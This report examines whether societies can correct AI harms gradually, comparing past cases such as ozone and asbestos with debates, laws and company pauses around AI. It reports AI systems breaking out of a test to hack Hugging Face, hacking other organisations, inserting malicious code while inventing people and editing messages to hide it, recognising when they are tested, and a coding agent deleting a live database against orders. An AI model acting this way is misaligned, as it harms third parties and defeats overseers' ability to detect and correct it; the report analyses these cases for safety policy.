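Airlines found a partial solution after a near miss that went largely unreported. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for aviation, and the Federal Aviation Administration agreed to waive most penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. This made reporting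 safer for individuals and weakened the incentive for silence that Sagan describes.

It is less clear whether Sagan's evidence refutes the high-reliability school. Leveson and colleagues point out that one can read the same near misses as proof of luck or of strong defenses, since none caused a nuclear war. The failures to change procedures are better evidence for Sagan, because a highly reliable organization should learn even from events that end well. But Sagan did not count how often commands quietly fixed a problem, and he concludes in the book that the military performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

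### The delay condition

The cases suggest a condition for gradual correction to work. From the day people start using a technology,

t(see) + t(explain) + t(agree) + t(take effect) < T

where T is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. This is the operator's time budget on the scale of a society, with years or decades in place of seconds.

CFCs went on sale around 1930, and rich countries had largely stopped making them 66 years later. A group led by NASA scientists used a model to estimate that, without any controls, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065, 135 years after CFCs went on sale. The correction came in time, decades before that point. Crutzen estimated that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, severe ozone loss might have come in less than 50 years.

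Whether harm is irreversible depends on whether one considers a society or the people in it. Britain could ban asbestos after a century and carry on, but the ban could not help a worker who had inhaled the dust in 1960. Societies could recover from asbestos and leaded gasoline even though a great many people could not. Those societies survived slow correction because the harm, though terrible, was limited, so these cases do not show that slow correction is safe in general.

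The speed at which harm grows matters as much as the speed of the response. Suppose people notice a problem when it has reached a fraction f of the irreversible level, and it doubles every d years. The time left is

d × log₂(1/f)

If they notice it at 1 percent of that level, they have about 66 years to act if it doubles every ten years, 13 years if every two years, and a little over three years if every six months. The ozone correction took 13 years from warning to treaty. The same institutions, responding equally well, would have succeeded easily with a ten-year doubling time and failed with a six-month one.

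People can change both sides of the inequality. Confidential reporting and testing before use shorten the time needed to see and explain a problem. Decision makers can also try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium enrichment because it couldn't wait to learn whether one method had failed. Containment and a slower introduction increase T. The early rules for gene splicing did this by confining experiments to secure laboratories while researchers learned how dangerous they were.

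Even when T is large, people may not use the time they have. Morone and Woodhouse wrote in the 1980s that harm from global warming was at least half a century away, and that no country had yet done more than research. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stays in the air for centuries, so warming does not reverse when emissions stop. To prevent a given amount of warming, people therefore have to act well before they would feel its full effects.

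## Whether gradual correction can work for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument that AI will leave enough time for gradual correction. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society slowly enough for people and institutions to stay in control of it. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

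### The argument for correction

Their argument depends on the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. Narayanan, in slides published by the World Bank, separates invention (a new method, such as a large language model), innovation (a product, such as a code editor that uses one) and diffusion (people adopting the product and adjusting to it). Invention may be fast, but diffusion takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

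AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to notice failures while they are still small. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it on real patients found that it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. The failure was serious, but it could affect only patients at hospitals that had bought the tool.

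Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world, and argue that people should limit the power. A company would be foolish to let a system run a factory before it had proved reliable at less important work, so any tendency to misinterpret instructions would show up while the stakes were low. They recommend audits, automatic circuit breakers and strict limits on what a system can access, so their argument does not depend on an alert operator.

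They recommend resilience for the dangers that remain, much as Wildavsky did. They say governments should collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defenses that would help however AI develops. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used system could then affect everyone.

### The argument that the first serious failure may be the last

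By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot learn through trial and error to handle existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to handle poisonous foods, car crashes and industrial accidents that way, but societies have to foresee an existential disaster and prevent it. Their institutions, however, developed in response to dangers that left survivors.

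Bostrom's point follows almost from the definition, so few people dispute it, but people disagree about whether AI poses this kind of risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it does. They say that safety methods can be tested only before any AI system could overpower humanity, but have to work on the first attempt once one could. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

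Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that weaker systems will fail first, but they doubt that fixing those failures will teach engineers enough, because a system that can escape correction is in a new situation and may behave differently. They also think engineers will struggle to find the causes of failures, since developers grow AI models through training and don't understand most of what happens inside them.

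Suppose a safety method has worked on 20 successively stronger models. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives the method a 21/22 chance, or about 95 percent, of working on the next model. But the rule assumes that the next trial is like the others. If the next model is the first that could evade its developers, the 20 successes are much weaker evidence that the method will work.

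### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree about whether small failures will come before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this because they think people decide how much power a system gets and can increase it step by step. The subtitle of their later post, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), states their view: "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts." Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect small failures to come first for the failures that matter most, because they think a sufficiently capable system could take power that nobody had given it.

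Slow diffusion doesn't settle whether gradual correction can work for AI. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay by a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is normal. A technology's effects can spread slowly until the technology reaches a dangerous level. The critic concedes, however, that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

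The two sides disagree less than the book titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay with several forecasters who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems that could replace people at nearly everything, and that today's AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagree about whether such limits on AI's use will be enough.

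### The failures of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills. To get the test answers, they worked for a weekend to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

More cases soon came out. A testing company had mistakenly given models from OpenAI and Anthropic access to the internet, and the models broke into other organizations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given models internet access on purpose. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to approve it. When someone else pointed out that the code was malicious, the model edited its earlier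 messages to make them look harmless.

These incidents support the premise that small failures come first. No one was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and the companies found out what had happened and published it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

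But the break-in also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the premise. Nobody had granted the models access to Hugging Face. They got it because they were good at hacking, so their capability gave them power without permission. A defender of the normal-technology view could reply that the test's security was poor and that better containment would have kept the models in. That may be true, but safety would then depend on containment improving at least as fast as the models do.

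Detecting the behavior also took at least several days in each case, and sometimes weeks or months. Those delays did little harm in 2026, but with more capable models they could use up most of the time available to stop an attack.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It recommends stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods. As with asbestos, the obstacle to correction in these cases is that people don't do what they already know to do.

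### What the military changed

The US military has changed its targeting software since the strike on the school in Minab. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. The report appeared in September, about seven months after the strike. That is quick compared with NORAD, which built a separate test facility only after a second false alarm.

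The upgrade is meant to address outdated records like the school's. How much it helps depends on whether Maven compares each record with recent satellite images, which would add an independent check, or rereads the same database, which could let the same mistake through again. The upgrade alone also doesn't restore the civilian-harm reviewers the Pentagon had cut. And the military learned this lesson from a terrible failure rather than a small one.

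Fixing Maven also did not address the case of an intelligence analyst who relied on a chatbot. The government had no common standard for checking AI-generated information when CNN reported the false warning about a Chinese ship in September, and it does not seem to have published one by early December. Three months is a short time for a government to write a standard, and some commands may have tightened their own rules privately. But those changes would protect only the commands that made them, much as United's warning in 1974 protected only its own pilots.

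Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. A standard requiring analysts to label AI-generated findings and list the original evidence would help with both problems.

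### Whether people will see the failures

People can't correct a failure they don't see. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports on AISI's tests of whether monitors can catch AI agents doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Unlike lead, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. This is a different problem from the one with leaded gasoline, where the harm to each child was too small to notice. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so good behavior in those tests is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine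 whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Despite this finding, people can still see some of what AI systems do. Investigators reconstructed the summer's incidents in detail, and a developer can still see that an agent has deleted a file. The weakening matters most for failures that cause no obvious damage at first. Testers also have less time and money for each model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and rising computing costs are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models.

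Governments have started to require AI developers to report failures. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for such reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The White House and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

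These deadlines start only once a company knows about an incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks or months it took to detect some of the summer's break-ins. California's definition of a critical incident also leaves out many near misses. It counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, though it does cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Aviation's confidential reporting system has been valuable largely because it collects reports of events in which nobody was hurt.

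Published frameworks may not reveal much either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions. He supports audits and risk reports but worries that a reluctant company could easily satisfy such rules on paper.

### How quickly laws take effect

Illinois went further than California or New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

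AI may improve a great deal after a law is signed but before it has any effect. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking and security tasks leading models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. METR, a research group with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

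The table shows each law's lead time alongside the growth of an ability that doubles every six months or every three months. It assumes the Illinois audits start in January 2028.

| | Signed | Takes effect | Lead time | Growth if doubling takes six months | Growth if doubling takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: frameworks and incident reports | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
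| New York: frameworks and faster incident reports | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| Illinois: independent audits | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months | 8 times | 64 times |

A model that can work on a task for eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. The laws also don't go out of date at this rate, because a duty to report incidents or submit to an audit applies to whatever model a company has at the time. And legislators have moved quickly by historical standards. California's law took effect a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the United States took about 50 years to start removing lead from gasoline.

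But even if legislators act faster than their predecessors did, they may still be too late. The attack that Amodei fears could become possible between March and September 2027, before any Illinois audit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. If these estimates are roughly right, much of the correction before 2028 will depend on the companies.

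### Whether companies will slow down

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior fits what people intend. No incident had prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

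The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its other research. Each day of delay in pretraining therefore postpones dangerous capabilities by between 1/21 and 1/14 of a day.

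Even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, six weeks of work on its stated purpose, improving security and alignment, could reduce the risk. But outsiders can't easily judge how much work was done. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when the work is finished. The commentary still argues that Anthropic did change its schedule, because its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

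Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Because the wait applies to each new model in turn, the total delay can be longer than a single waiting period. The AI Futures Project estimated the effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate a 126-day delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

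| | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

These are medians or single results from an uncertain model, and they assume that companies keep up the wait throughout. Even so, they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

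Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and AI's benefits are so great. Both accept that AI is currently progressing too fast for safety work to keep up.

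Competition discourages any company from acting on that view alone. In a July 2026 letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours quotes this provision as evidence that companies can't slow down on their own.

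OpenAI later proposed a way around the problem. On November 30, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each limit, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behavior reliably. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the cost of pausing alone as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

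The limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the pieces of text that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better predictions give a lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it does not measure everything a model can do, because later training can add skills without improving the prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore use it alongside other evaluations.

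A common limit would remove much of the penalty for caution, but Pachocki, who suggested the idea a week earlier, did not specify what the initial limit should be or when it might take effect. There is also no binding agreement yet that could include it. Leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September, but Trump described it as "morally binding", not legally enforceable.

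The ozone treaty succeeded partly because CFC makers could sell substitutes. AI companies have a partial equivalent, because they can keep selling the models they already have. 80,000 Hours argues that businesses and scientists are nowhere near making the most of those models. But a company that sells an older model while its rivals release better ones will lose customers, so this substitute is attractive only if the rivals also stop releasing new ones.

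### Harms that people can undo

How much these delays matter depends on whether people can reverse the harm. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it to make no changes. The agent's messages indicated that the data was gone for good, but Lemkin restored it. Replit then separated its customers' test databases from their live ones. This is how gradual correction should work. The user saw the damage at once, the cause was clear, and the company had the power and a commercial reason to fix it.

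The deaths in Minab are irreversible, but the military could still change its software afterward and reduce the chance of another such strike.

Trial and error becomes a gamble when any failure might be one that a society can't recover from. If each failure has a probability q of being unrecoverable, the chance that at least one of n failures is unrecoverable is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million, 100 failures carry a risk of about one in 10,000 that people can't recover from at least one of them, which may be acceptable given what people learn from the failures, but if q is one in 100, the risk is 63 percent. For the deleted database, q was clearly near the low end. The two sides disagree about how quickly q will rise as AI systems become more capable, and the failures of 2026 can't settle this because people recovered from all of them.

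Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, it can't recall the copies strangers have made the way Waymo could recall its taxis' software. Bengio and colleagues note that the risks then spread irreversibly and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Published weights also let researchers study and adapt a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor see openness as a source of resilience. The risks and benefits both last as long as people keep copies.

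Bengio and colleagues estimate that published models are three to 12 months behind the best private ones. When a private model first acquires a dangerous skill, defenders have about that long before anyone can download a model with the same skill, unless developers withhold that model or successfully alter it. The lead time before Illinois's audits is longer. Software companies can use the private model during this interval to find and patch flaws in their software. Bengio and colleagues also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a dangerous virus even after the model that helped design it can no longer be withdrawn.
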